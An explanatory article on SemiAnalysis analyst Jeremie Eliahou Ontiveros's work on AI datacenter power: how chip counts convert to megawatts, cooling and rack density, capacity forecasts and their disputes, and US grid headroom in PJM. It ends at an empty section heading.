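# Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros on datacenter power as a constraint on AI scaling

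## Ontiveros's work and how AI chips translate into power demand

Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros is a research analyst at SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on AI hardware and infrastructure. He studies how much electricity AI datacenters need, how fast companies can build them and where their power will come from. A datacenter is a building that supplies electricity to servers and removes their heat. AI companies fill datacenters with specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) made by Nvidia, which they use to train and run models. Since March 2024, Ontiveros and his colleagues have argued that shortages of datacenters and power can hold back the growth of AI computing even when chips are plentiful.

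Ontiveros previously worked in long-only equity investing (buying shares without betting against any), according to his SemiAnalysis staff profile, *Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros*. He is now a managing director in charge of three "models", the firm's word for datasets with forecasts attached. One tracks datacenter capacity site by site. An energy model converts that capacity into demand on utilities and generating equipment, and an industrials model follows more than 500 suppliers of items such as transformers and cooling loops. In *Datacenter Industry Model*, SemiAnalysis markets the first model to cloud companies watching their rivals, makers of chips and electrical equipment, and investors. The firm thus earns money from people who act on its forecasts, which gives it a reason to get the numbers right but also some interest in scarcity, since few people pay to track something in ample supply.

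Nearly all the reports have several authors, and the order of their names doesn't show who contributed which ideas. The newsletter site lists Ontiveros first on a February 2025 report about cooling, while SemiAnalysis' *Archive*, on the firm's main website, lists his colleague Dylan Patel first on the same report. The views in the reports therefore belong to Ontiveros and his co-authors jointly. He gives his own views in interviews such as Yet Another Value Podcast's *SemiAnalysis' Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros on all things datacenter / power* (2025). Some of the data are also behind paywalls. In *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024) published their method and main totals for free but limited the breakdown of equipment spending to subscribers, and the site-level data are in a model sold separately. Outsiders can therefore redo the arithmetic, but they can't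 check the counts used in it.

### From chips to megawatts

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the amount used over a period, measured in watt-hours. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1*, illustrate the difference with a US home, which can draw up to 10 kilowatts (kW) at any moment but averages about 1.2 kW, or roughly 10,600 kilowatt-hours over a year. Energy use determines most of an electricity bill, but cables, transformers and grid connections must be able to carry peak power.

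The power that a given number of chips draws from the grid depends on three quantities. Critical IT power is the electrical capacity available to servers and network equipment, excluding cooling and other building loads. Datacenter landlords price their space by it. Utilisation is the average share of that capacity the equipment uses, which Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put at 50–60% for ordinary cloud computing and above 80% for AI training. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total power entering a datacenter divided by the power its IT equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.25, each watt used for computing requires another quarter of a watt for cooling and losses.

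Patel and colleagues work through a cluster of 20,480 H100s, the Nvidia chip that dominated AI training at the time. The H100 has a thermal design power of 700 W, the heat its cooling system has to be able to remove. Processors, memory and network cards in the same server add about 575 W per chip, which makes 1,275 W. Storage, management servers and switches elsewhere in the cluster bring the total to 1,389 W, so the chip itself accounts for only about half of the power that it causes an operator to buy. The rest is multiplication:

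- 20,480 chips × 1,389 W = 28.4 megawatts (MW) of critical IT power.
- 28.4 MW × 80% utilisation = 22.8 MW that the equipment uses on average.
- 22.8 MW × a PUE of 1.25 = 28.4 MW drawn from the grid on average.
- Over the 8,760 hours of a year, that is 249,185 megawatt-hours (MWh), or $20.7 million at $0.083 per kilowatt-hour.

The first and third results match only because 0.8 × 1.25 happens to equal 1. Repeating the calculation with one input changed at a time shows that they differ under other assumptions.

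| Utilisation | PUE | Average grid draw | Energy per year | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 28.4 MW | 249,185 MWh | $20.7 million |
| 60% | 1.25 | 21.3 MW | 186,900 MWh | $15.5 million |
| 100% | 1.25 | 35.6 MW | 311,500 MWh | $25.9 million |
| 80% | 1.10 | 25.0 MW | 219,300 MWh | $18.2 million |
| 80% | 1.50 | 34.1 MW | 299,000 MWh | $24.8 million |

Critical IT power is 28.4 MW in every row. The row at 100% matters most when negotiating the grid connection, because an operator who secured only the expected average of 28.4 MW would run short whenever all the chips worked at once.

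The watts per chip are an estimate. Seven months later, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues gave about 25.9 MW for a cluster of nearly the same size, about 9% less. They probably assumed a leaner set of servers, since the earlier example used Nvidia's own DGX configuration, which has more storage than most buyers install. The difference hardly matters for one building, but across a forecast of many gigawatts (thousands of megawatts) it equals the output of several power stations.

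The Uptime Institute, an industry body, surveys operators and reports an average PUE of around 1.6. In *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (2025) object that the survey largely leaves out hyperscalers, the companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta that run very large cloud datacenters. They put Google and Meta at about 1.1 and Microsoft and Amazon at about 1.15. PUE can also get worse when a datacenter saves power, because fans inside a server count as IT equipment. Suppose a hall uses 100 kW for servers and 25 kW for cooling, a PUE of 1.25. If liquid cooling removes 10 kW of server fans and changes nothing else, total power falls from 125 to 115 kW, but PUE rises to 1.28.

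### Why buildings rather than chips

In their March 2024 report, Patel and colleagues expected chip production to improve markedly that year and worldwide demand for critical IT power to double between 2023 and 2026. They argued that some hyperscalers and colocation firms (which rent out datacenter capacity) had not prepared in time and would have chips on order with nowhere suitable to put them.

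Spare capacity in existing buildings was of limited use for training because half-empty halls in different cities could not be combined into one cluster. A training run divides one job among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the chips need to be near one another. The report's rule of thumb is that racks, the cabinets that hold servers, should stand within 30 metres of the cluster's network core. The optical links that Nvidia typically uses between GPUs and the first layer of switches reach 50 metres, and longer-range ones cost far more. Operators can spread inference, the running of finished models for users, over many sites, so its limit is the total capacity of a region.

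Power density was also a constraint. An ordinary server uses about 1 kW and an AI server more than 10. Most colocation halls could deliver about 12 kW to a rack, enough for one server of eight H100s at 10.2 kW, so the 20,480-chip cluster would fill 2,560 racks. Operators could leave rows empty and send 24 kW to each remaining rack. By the report's figures, the extra floor space adds only 2–3% to the cost of owning an AI cluster. Low density therefore did not by itself keep AI out of old halls, but it used up buildings faster and spread clusters out until cable lengths became a problem.

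Upgrading those halls was often impractical because there might be no room for more generators and transformers, and liquid cooling required new plumbing. That left new construction, which is slow. This doesn't make buildings a permanent limit. By October 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel were writing in *Datacenters 2027* that the shortage could move to chips.

### From the substation to the rack

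The *Datacenter Anatomy* reports explain what a datacenter contains and therefore why it takes a long time to build. Electricity reaches a large campus at high voltage, typically 138,000 volts or more. Raising the voltage reduces the current needed to deliver the same power, and the loss in a wire rises with the square of the current, so engineers keep the voltage high until the power is close to the machines. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe how transformers in an on-site substation first step the voltage down to between 11,000 and 33,000 volts. Manufacturers generally build these large transformers to order, with lead times of more than a year, and few companies make the special steel for their cores.

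Switchgear, metal cabinets of circuit breakers and meters, then distributes the power to smaller transformers beside each data hall, which lower the voltage to 415 volts. Each transformer has a generator next to it, usually diesel, and a switch that changes over to the generator if the utility supply fails. A generator needs about a minute to start and reach full output, so the servers' power also passes through an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries that responds within about ten milliseconds and holds five to ten minutes of charge. Copper bars or cables then carry the power along the rows to the racks.

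Much of this equipment is spare. If a site needs ten transformers, N+1 redundancy means buying eleven and 2N means buying twenty. Large facilities commonly use N+1 for transformers and generators and 2N for battery systems, so staff can take any unit out of service without interrupting the servers. A campus with a peak load of 150 MW might install three large transformers when two could carry the load, and run each at about two thirds of its rating. Hyperscalers often save money by installing four independent power systems when three can carry the load, which requires a third more equipment than the minimum, compared with twice the minimum under 2N.

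Nameplate capacity, the maximum output or load a manufacturer rates its equipment for, differs from the computing a site can support, partly because of redundancy. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues examine a Microsoft building with an estimated 48 MW of critical IT power and five halls, each with four generators. If all twenty generators are 3 MW units, they total 60 MW. The extra 12 MW has to cover cooling, other building loads and any margin. Press reports could therefore describe the same building as a "60 MW datacenter" or a "48 MW datacenter".

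### Heat, dense racks and Meta's demolished building

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. In an air-cooled hall, a metal heat sink draws heat from the chip, and fans blow it into the room. Indoor cooling units pull the hot air across coils of cold water. The water then goes to a chiller, a very large refrigerator that transfers the heat to a refrigerant and then to the outside air, either directly or through a cooling tower. Chillers are usually the biggest users of electricity after the servers. One chiller model in Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues' cooling report needs 500 kW to remove 2 MW of heat on a 35°C day, which alone would add 0.25 to a site's PUE. Hyperscalers lowered their PUE largely by avoiding chillers. They let servers run warm, with incoming air often above 30°C, and cool the halls with outside air or evaporating water for as much of the year as the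 climate allows.

Nvidia's GB200 system, announced in March 2024, broke with this arrangement by packing 72 GPUs into one rack that draws up to 130 kW. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues attribute this density to networking. Copper cables cost less than optical links and use less power, but at very high speeds they reach only a couple of metres, so chips that communicate over copper have to share a rack. The cooling report's rule of thumb is that each kilowatt needs at least 165 cubic feet of air a minute, so air-cooling a 130 kW rack would take more than 21,000 cubic feet a minute. Even a radiator mounted on the rack's rear door can handle only 30–40 kW, or somewhat over 50 kW with extra fans.

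Liquid cooling removes the same heat in much less space than air cooling. Coolant runs through a cold plate, a metal block with fine channels that sits on the chip, and carries the heat to a coolant distribution unit. The unit contains pumps and a heat exchanger, which passes the heat to the building's water loop without mixing the two liquids. The water then goes to a chiller or, if it is sufficiently warmer than the outdoor air, straight to an outdoor cooler.

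Meta had the most to lose from the change. Its standard building, known as the "H" for its shape, was among the most efficient anywhere, and the company's average PUE was 1.08. The "H" was efficient partly because it was very large for the power it used, which let its fans turn slowly (a fan running 10% slower uses about 27% less energy). Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Google's buildings deliver more than three times as much power per square foot and take six or seven months to put up, against about two years for an "H". Meta demolished an "H" that was under construction and replaced it with a new design for AI; according to the 2025 report, it did this with several. The demolition is visible from above, but the power figures are estimates from permits, utility filings and generator counts, because hyperscalers do not publish them. The analysts also infer that Meta came to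 value speed and density more than efficiency, which is a sound inference given that it tore down a half-built datacenter with a near-perfect PUE.

Racks have since come to draw more power. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) gives 120–140 kW for the GB200 and its successor, the GB300, and 180–220 kW for the Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia scheduled to ship in the second half of 2026. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes its cooling for 227 kW. The new rack's compute trays have no fans and can be cooled with water as warm as 45°C, which makes chillers unnecessary in many climates. However, Chu and colleagues found that most operators of the previous generation were still designing for 20–30°C.

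The range of 180–220 kW per rack comes from a software setting. Operators can let each GPU draw up to 2,300 W or limit it to 1,800 W, and the higher setting adds about 20% to the rack's power for a much smaller gain in performance. Some hyperscalers and AI labs already ran earlier chips below their maximum, partly because they were short of power. This makes it harder to convert chip counts to megawatts. Nvidia fits 40,000 of the new GPUs into a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kW each. At 220 kW per rack, the racks alone would need 122 MW, so Nvidia's figure depends on operators holding power below the maximum. Supermicro allots 5 MW to every 1,152 GPUs, or about 4.3 kW each, which would put about 23,000 GPUs in a 100 MW site.

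## Forecasting how much datacenter capacity will be built

SemiAnalysis estimates AI's demand for datacenter capacity from chip shipments and the supply from the buildings, then compares the two. To estimate demand, its analysts forecast shipments of each type of AI chip and multiply them by the power each chip needs, including power for servers and switches. For example, Patel and colleagues calculated in March 2024 that the more than 3 million GPUs Wall Street expected Nvidia to ship that year would need over 4,200 MW of critical IT power, nearly a tenth of the world's datacenter capacity.

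The analysts forecast construction site by site. In 2024 they followed about 1,100 datacenters in North America and took regional totals for everywhere else from another research firm. SemiAnalysis now tracks more than 5,000 facilities through five stages, using different evidence for each. Property records and permits show that someone is assembling land. Satellite images then show grading, foundations and steel. Once the roof is on, the size of the generator yard and cooling plant indicates how much power the site is designed to use. Utility filings and freedom-of-information requests show when the site gets electricity, and power draw and chip shipments indicate when servers are running. The analysts estimate a building's completion date by adding the operator's usual construction time to the observed start. They forecast six quarters ahead this way, according to TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis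 on the AI Power Crisis* (2026), a summary of an interview.

Comparing the forecasts for chips and datacenters shows which companies will be short of chips or of datacenters to house them. Even the 9% gap between the firm's two H100 estimates could make a balanced market look undersupplied.

### Which projects count

Announcing a datacenter costs almost nothing, so much depends on which announcements a forecaster believes. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, treat a project as credible once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of the following:

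- land, through a purchase, a long lease or an exclusivity agreement;
- a defined source of power, from the grid or from generators on site;
- approved permits, including air permits for any generators.

Orders for equipment with long lead times are also evidence that a project will be built, because they require deposits. Projects without enough evidence are generally forecast for 2028 or later. A datacenter can take more than four years to deliver after the land is bought.

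Cloudburst, a developer in Texas, shows what happens without such a filter. In February 2025 it announced a 1.2 GW campus whose first 50 MW would open in the third quarter of 2026, later delayed by a quarter. It broke ground that November, but by June 2026 it had not started on the building's shell. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, some public estimates had the entire 1.2 GW opening in 2026, which Cloudburst never promised. A tracker that used those estimates would record a delay of 1,200 MW, although the developer was late with only 50 MW.

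### Estimating capacity from chillers

Colossus 2, a Memphis datacenter owned by Elon Musk's xAI, is a good example of measuring capacity from above. xAI bought the warehouse in March 2025. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted 119 air-cooled chillers on the site as of 22 August and estimated their total cooling capacity at roughly 200 MW, or about 1.68 MW per chiller.

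The same ratio can be tested on an OpenAI building in Texas. 3DTested's *OpenAI's gargantuan data center is even bigger than Elon Musk's xAI Colossus*, citing SemiAnalysis data, reports that the building has about 300 MW of IT capacity and 210 "air-cooled substations", evidently a garbled reference to chillers. At 1.68 MW each, 210 chillers could remove 353 MW of heat, 18% more than the servers would produce. Some excess capacity makes sense because chillers also remove heat from other equipment and operators install spares.

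The OpenAI building has 1.43 MW of IT capacity per chiller. At that ratio, Colossus 2 would have about 170 MW rather than 200. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that 200 MW would support about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs; 170 MW would support about 94,000. Both buildings' figures come from SemiAnalysis, so this comparison tests whether its estimates are consistent, but is only weak evidence of whether they are right.

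Chillers also appear before the computing capacity comes online. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large sites using images, permits and company statements, saw chillers in place at the first building of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, in late June 2025. It puts the start of full operation about three months later.

### How the 2024 forecast has held up

Patel and colleagues projected that worldwide demand for critical IT power would rise from 49 GW in 2023 to 96 GW in 2026, growth of 25% a year, with AI accounting for about 40 GW of the 2026 total. They derived these numbers from chips alone and warned that the supply of buildings looked different. The figures are slightly inconsistent, because the report attributes 90% of the growth to AI, which would be 42 GW, more than the roughly 40 GW it projects for all AI in 2026.

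The forecast was still bold. Patel and colleagues expected AI to pass 10 GW by early 2025, while the International Energy Agency (IEA) had suggested that AI datacenters would use 90 terawatt-hours in 2026, an average of about 10 GW.

SemiAnalysis wrote in a December 2025 report that its 2024 work had put US AI demand at 3 GW in 2023 and over 28 GW by 2026, and called this "very accurate". The firm was assessing its own forecast before 2026 had begun, and independent statistics can't easily confirm the assessment. The IEA and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, mainly estimate electricity used over a year, which depends on utilisation and PUE as well as critical IT power. Epoch AI's site tracker covers only the largest campuses.

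The forecast has so far been right in direction, though. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana passed 1 GW in March 2026, according to satellite analysis in Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. That one site had about a tenth of the capacity that the IEA figure implied for the whole world. The stronger claim of "very accurate" remains unproven.

### Was half of 2026's capacity late or cancelled?

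In February 2026 Sightline Climate, a market intelligence firm, estimated that 30–50% of the large datacenter capacity due worldwide that year would not open by year-end. Sightline Climate (2026) counted at least 16 GW due across about 140 projects. Around 5 GW was under construction and 11 GW had only been announced, although building typically takes 12 to 18 months. The estimate mostly reflected delays rather than cancellations. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported just nine cancellations in Sightline's database, and a Sightline analyst expected additions in 2026 to beat the record set in 2025.

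Bloomberg then used Sightline's US data in a story on 1 April. *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*, in Tom's Hardware, relayed Bloomberg's report that about 12 GW was due in the US and a third of it was under construction. TechSpot then presented the worldwide 16 GW as a US figure, and an estimate of worldwide delays was now being reported as US cancellations.

Knuhtsen and colleagues replied in June that, over six months, their forecast of what North American hyperscalers would have built for themselves by the end of 2026 had moved by only about 1%, and their colocation forecast by less than 5%. They argued that Sightline missed most of the construction, since the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under way. An outside count gives this some support. Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* reports that the property firm CBRE found 2,882 MW under construction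 in Atlanta alone in the first half of 2026. But Sightline's 5 GW included only capacity due in 2026, and sites under construction in Atlanta may be due in 2027 or later, so the comparison exaggerates Sightline's error by an unknown amount.

The reply also argues that most of the supposedly delayed capacity was never going to open in 2026. Sightline's own findings partly support this. Its analyst told Latitude Media, in *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*, that delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer developers.

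But established builders also fall behind schedule. Latitude Media also reported that QTS, a large developer, still had about a quarter of a nearly 5 GW pipeline under construction after promising to finish it by the end of 2025. Cleanview found that two Abilene buildings due online in March 2026 were still offline in June. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center* reports that SynMax, which analyses satellite images, saw possible delays at about 40% of the sites it examined for the Financial Times.

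Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of date. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays Are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* measures delays against the date in a company's earnings guidance or in the records of SynMax's data partner, IIR Energy. SemiAnalysis measures them against its own forecast, which already allows for developers' optimism, so a building can be three months late by SynMax's measure and still meet SemiAnalysis's date. The SemiAnalysis measure is more useful for estimating how much capacity will exist, provided its original allowance for optimism was right. Even if SemiAnalysis barely changes its forecast, that is reassuring only if the buildings then open.

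According to WireByte's *US Datacenter Capacity Delays Raise Concerns* (2026), the investment bank Jefferies counted 24 GW of capacity planned in the US for 2026, of which 12 GW was under construction. This supports SemiAnalysis's claim about how much capacity Sightline had missed, although only half of the planned capacity was under construction.

Nebius, a company that rents out GPUs, had a real delay at its New Jersey campus. In March 2025 the developer, DataOne, promised 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. The shell went up quickly, but suppliers delivered late and the mechanical and electrical work took much longer. A satellite image from 15 December showed workers still installing the second batch of chillers. Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that about 25 MW was running and that the full 50 MW would follow in January or February. Ten or eleven months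 for 50 MW is fast by the industry's standards, but slower than DataOne promised.

The other project was in Denton, Texas, where Core Scientific was preparing a site for the cloud company CoreWeave. Core Scientific first planned to begin deliveries to CoreWeave by mid-2025, then promised 250 MW by the end of the year. It blamed the delay on permits, a redesign for new Nvidia servers, weather and construction problems. An image from late October showed several buildings with no chillers, and SemiAnalysis warned its clients before CoreWeave reported its results. SemiAnalysis also claims to have "successfully predicted" that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026. It made this claim in June 2026, when the prediction matched CoreWeave's own guidance but the year still had six months left.

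Sightline renamed itself Currence in June and doesn't appear to have answered the criticism directly. In *The IPO boom is back, baby!*, its founders, Zou and Taylor, wrote that roughly half of announced US capacity would never get built. This differs from the claim about 2026, and SemiAnalysis would hardly object to it, since SemiAnalysis itself discounts many early projects. In *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, Patrizio (2026) was still reporting 16 GW due and 5 GW under construction in late July, though five months of building should have changed the 5 GW figure.

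### Fifty gigawatts in 2027

In October 2026 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that the world would add about 50 GW of datacenter capacity in 2027, and estimated that 60 GW was already under construction. They compared the 2027 additions to all the capacity the industry had built by the end of 2024. That comparison is loose, because their 2024 report put demand at 49 GW for 2023. They report that the investor Brad Gerstner, on a podcast, called an earlier SemiAnalysis figure of 43 GW too aggressive and guessed 25 GW on a "hunch".

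Their best evidence is 40 campuses with more than 24 GW due in 2027. Most of these were over halfway done, with cooling and electrical equipment already installed outside. If they open on time, their capacity will nearly reach Gerstner's total, even without the several hundred other sites at an advanced stage. They also cite almost $1 trillion of non-cancellable leases signed during 2026, which show that tenants are committed but don't speed up the delivery of transformers.

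Rival counts for 2027 mostly cover only the US. CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) reports that Sightline found 21.5 GW announced and 6.3 GW under construction. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* reports that IIR Energy expected about 37 GW, including projects totaling 20 GW that had not begun clearing land by early August. Because the median project takes 18 months from the start of land clearing, SynMax expected only somewhere in the low 20s of gigawatts to be completed.

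SynMax's estimate suggests that Gerstner's is too low, because it would leave almost none of Gerstner's total for the rest of the world. It is also lower than SemiAnalysis' forecast. *US Grid Constraints* has the US going from "+21GW in 2026 to +84GW by 2030". These must be annual additions, since a cumulative 84 GW would mean that building slowed after 2026, and the report forecasts a boom. Growth at a constant percentage rate between the two figures gives about 30 GW for 2027, roughly a third more than SynMax expects. Some of that gap could be a difference in definitions, as the report models gross power, which includes cooling.

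Longer forecasts differ even more. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) expects roughly 100 GW of new capacity worldwide from 2026 to 2030, and TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) expects somewhat over 100 GW in five years. On SemiAnalysis' numbers, US additions in 2026 and world additions in 2027 alone would total 71 GW.

| Figure | Source | Region | What it measures |
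|---|---|---|---|
| 96 GW | Patel and colleagues | World | Total demand in 2026 |
| 16 GW | Sightline Climate | World | Large projects due in 2026 |
| 12 GW | Sightline data, via Tom's Hardware | US | Projects due in 2026 |
| 24 GW | Jefferies, via WireByte | US | Capacity planned for 2026 |
| 21 GW | SemiAnalysis | US | Additions in 2026 |
| 37 GW | IIR Energy, via Business Report | US | Projects due in 2027 |
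| Low 20s of GW | SynMax, via Business Report | US | Expected completions in 2027 |
| 50 GW | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | World | Additions in 2027 |
| 25 GW | Gerstner, via Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | World, by implication | Additions in 2027 |
| 100 GW | JLL | World | Additions over 2026–2030 |

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now builds the Colossus sites, has some of the most aggressive plans. In November, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, reported that the company had raised its 2027 target from 10 GW to about 13 GW, roughly what Google has built since 1999. They had identified sites for more than 9 GW and saw 3.6 GW under construction.

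Whether the remaining 9.4 GW can open by the end of 2027 depends almost entirely on building speed. At the usual 12 to 18 months, a site that broke ground in November 2026 would open between November 2027 and May 2028, so most of that capacity would be late. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that SpaceX built one Memphis building in about five months and expect another nearby to take four. At that pace, SpaceX could start as late as July 2027 and still finish that year. They also note that SpaceX often finds power for a site after construction has begun, and that the datacenters they expect (over 9 GW) exceed the power it manages (over 8 GW). By their firm's own test, a site without a defined power source needs both its land and its permits to be credible. They call the 13 GW "possible", which seems about right.

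If buildings are completed this quickly, chip supply may not keep up. The October report suggests that memory and logic chips could become the main constraint in 2027–28. Nvidia and Supermicro allow 2.5 to 4.3 kW per GPU for Vera Rubin systems, so filling 50 GW would take between 12 and 20 million GPUs. SynMax's *Placing the Bust* argues instead that power will stay scarce and any surplus will be in chips. The two firms disagree because they have different expectations for construction, so completions in 2027 should show which is closer.

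### From gigawatts to computing

People who forecast AI progress usually want to know how many calculations a datacenter can perform, rather than how many watts it uses. With the 2024 figure of 1,389 W per H100, 1 GW of critical IT power runs about 720,000 of the chips. Each can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, but real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds. Multiplying these together gives:

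720,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

Newer chips do more work per watt, so forecasters often count in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a site's computing. The count for a given amount of power depends considerably on the chip. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) counts 509,000 H100-equivalents for 421 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projects 4.2 million for a 2 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, due in late 2028. SynMax uses about 916 per megawatt. The last column below applies the same 40% and 100 days to each.

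| Basis | H100-equivalents per GW | Operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100s at 1,389 W | 720,000 | 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| SynMax | 916,000 | 3.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Epoch AI, Abilene | 1.2 million | 4.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Epoch AI, Shackelford County | 2.1 million | 7.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

A forecast of gigawatts can therefore be exactly right and still leave the amount of computing uncertain by a factor of three.

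ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* also uses SemiAnalysis' power data in such a conversion. It starts with a 400 MW datacenter and assigns 90% of the power, or 360 MW, to hardware. It then subtracts SemiAnalysis' estimate of 48 MW for ordinary processors and storage, which leaves 312 MW for GPUs. Dividing the 312 MW by 1,389 W would count the processors and storage twice, because the 1,389 W already includes them.

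Estimating the size of a company's models from its total computing is harder. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had taken under 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and that better algorithms had driven most of the recent gains in capability. A gigawatt of H100s could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about four days. Anyone who predicted a model's abilities by assuming that a gigawatt campus spent 100 days training it would have overestimated the training computation of most 2026 Claude models by a factor of at least 25. Kaplan still described computing as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and companies also need it for experiments and for serving users.

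## Finding sites with enough power: the US grid, linked sites, China and the Gulf

The US grid still powers most of the country's datacenters, but SemiAnalysis forecasts in a June 2026 report, with Ontiveros as first author, that the grid's spare capacity will turn negative by 2027. The firm tracks 40,000 power plants and other generating assets and predicts when new ones will start operating, using construction timelines and satellite images as it does for datacenters. In its *Energy Model*, it compares supply with expected demand in each electricity market separately, since a surplus in one region is of little use to a datacenter in another.

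### Why a gigawatt of solar counts for less than a gigawatt

Accredited capacity is the part of a power source's nameplate capacity that grid planners count on when supply is tight. Planners commonly estimate it using effective load carrying capability (ELCC), the extra demand a source lets the grid serve without making shortages more likely. Gas plants lose some credit because they break down. Solar panels and batteries lose more, and the loss grows as a grid adds more of them.

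A hypothetical grid has demand of 100 GW at 5 p.m. and 96 GW at 8 p.m., after dark. Solar panels produce half their rated output at 5 p.m., so the first 8 GW of panels supply 4 GW then, and other plants never have to supply more than 96 GW. Those panels receive a credit of 50%. The next 8 GW receive no credit, because other plants must still supply 96 GW at 8 p.m., when the panels produce no power.

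Batteries lose value as more are added because the peak left for other plants gets longer. Suppose demand is 100 GW for four hours, and 95 GW for the two hours before and the two hours after. The first 5 GW of four-hour batteries can cover all the demand above 95 GW, so each gigawatt of batteries lowers the peak by a full gigawatt. The other plants must then supply 95 GW for eight hours. Lowering that by one more gigawatt takes eight gigawatt-hours, or 2 GW of four-hour batteries, so each new battery is worth half as much as the earlier ones.

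Because of these effects, SemiAnalysis expects the US to add only about 15 GW of accredited capacity a year from all sources, even with more than 20 GW of new solar and more than 20 GW of new batteries. Gas plants would earn more credit, but the firm sees too few in advanced construction to add even 10 GW in either 2026 or 2027. Gas turbines and the transformers that connect generators to the grid now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months.

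Grid operators also calculate the credit differently. The Midwestern operator sets it by season, while Texas has no central capacity market and its planners give new solar no credit in some congested zones. SemiAnalysis therefore uses its own ELCC model to compare regions. Outsiders can't check the national total, but they can check the arithmetic for PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states and Washington, DC, because PJM publishes its figures.

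### Working out headroom for PJM

Grid headroom is accredited supply minus peak demand minus the required reserve. PJM buys capacity in advance through auctions. For the year starting in June 2027, it forecast peak demand of 164,579 MW and wanted a reserve of 20% on top. Langbein (2025), in *27/28 BRA Results*, gives the average credit for PJM's plants as 77.2% of nameplate capacity. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) lists a supply of 134,478 MW from the auction and 11,299 MW from utilities that arrange their own.

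- Accredited supply: 134,478 + 11,299 = 145,777 MW.
- Peak and reserve, in accredited units: 164,579 × 1.20 × 0.772 ≈ 152,400 MW.
- Headroom: 145,777 − 152,400 = −6,623 MW.

SemiAnalysis puts the shortfall at 6,517 MW, a figure that PJM also uses elsewhere. The difference is too small to matter.

The requirement is lower than peak demand because PJM credits every plant at the value of the next one added, so the credits add up to less than the whole fleet can deliver. Subtracting the raw peak from accredited supply would therefore give an apparent shortfall of almost 19 GW, even before counting any reserve.

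PJM's forecast peak already includes datacenters it expects to connect, so subtracting them from headroom would count them twice. With the shortfall, PJM would have a reserve of 14.4% instead of 20%. Shortages would be more likely than its standard of one event in ten years allows, but this isn't a forecast of blackouts. A price cap slightly increased the shortfall by excluding about 810 MW that owners had offered at higher prices.

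Still, this was the first time the auction had missed its target since it began in 2007. The next auction missed by more, with PJM (2026) reporting a shortfall of 6,831 MW for the year starting in June 2028.

| MW of accredited capacity | 2027/28 | 2028/29 |
|---|---|---|
| Bought in the auction | 134,478 | 138,318 |
| Arranged by utilities | 11,299 | 10,864 |
| Total supply | 145,777 | 149,182 |
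| Requirement | 152,400 | 156,013 |
| Shortfall | 6,623 | 6,831 |

Supply grew by 3.4 GW between the two auctions and the requirement by 3.6 GW. Three auctions in a row had reached the price cap by then, so the highest price PJM could offer wasn't attracting plants fast enough. This is good evidence for SemiAnalysis' argument in PJM's region.

The firm compares new accredited capacity in the US, at 15 GW a year rising to 20 GW or more by 2030, with datacenter additions of 21 GW in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. At PJM's ratio of capacity to load, 15 GW could support about 16 GW of new load, including factories and homes. In 2030, 20 GW could support about a quarter of the new datacenters if no other new load used that capacity.

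The size of the gap depends mostly on the datacenter forecast. SemiAnalysis' figures imply roughly 30 GW of US datacenter additions for 2027, which would leave the grid 14 GW short. SynMax's lower estimate would reduce the gap to about 6 GW. SemiAnalysis also concedes that utilities often struggle to measure their headroom and that skilled developers find "hidden" capacity. But a region with enough power plants can still lack the equipment to deliver the power. The report describes utilities that promise, for example, 500 MW for 2027 and later postpone it to 2029 because transformers and circuit breakers won't arrive in time.

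### Why queues overstate demand

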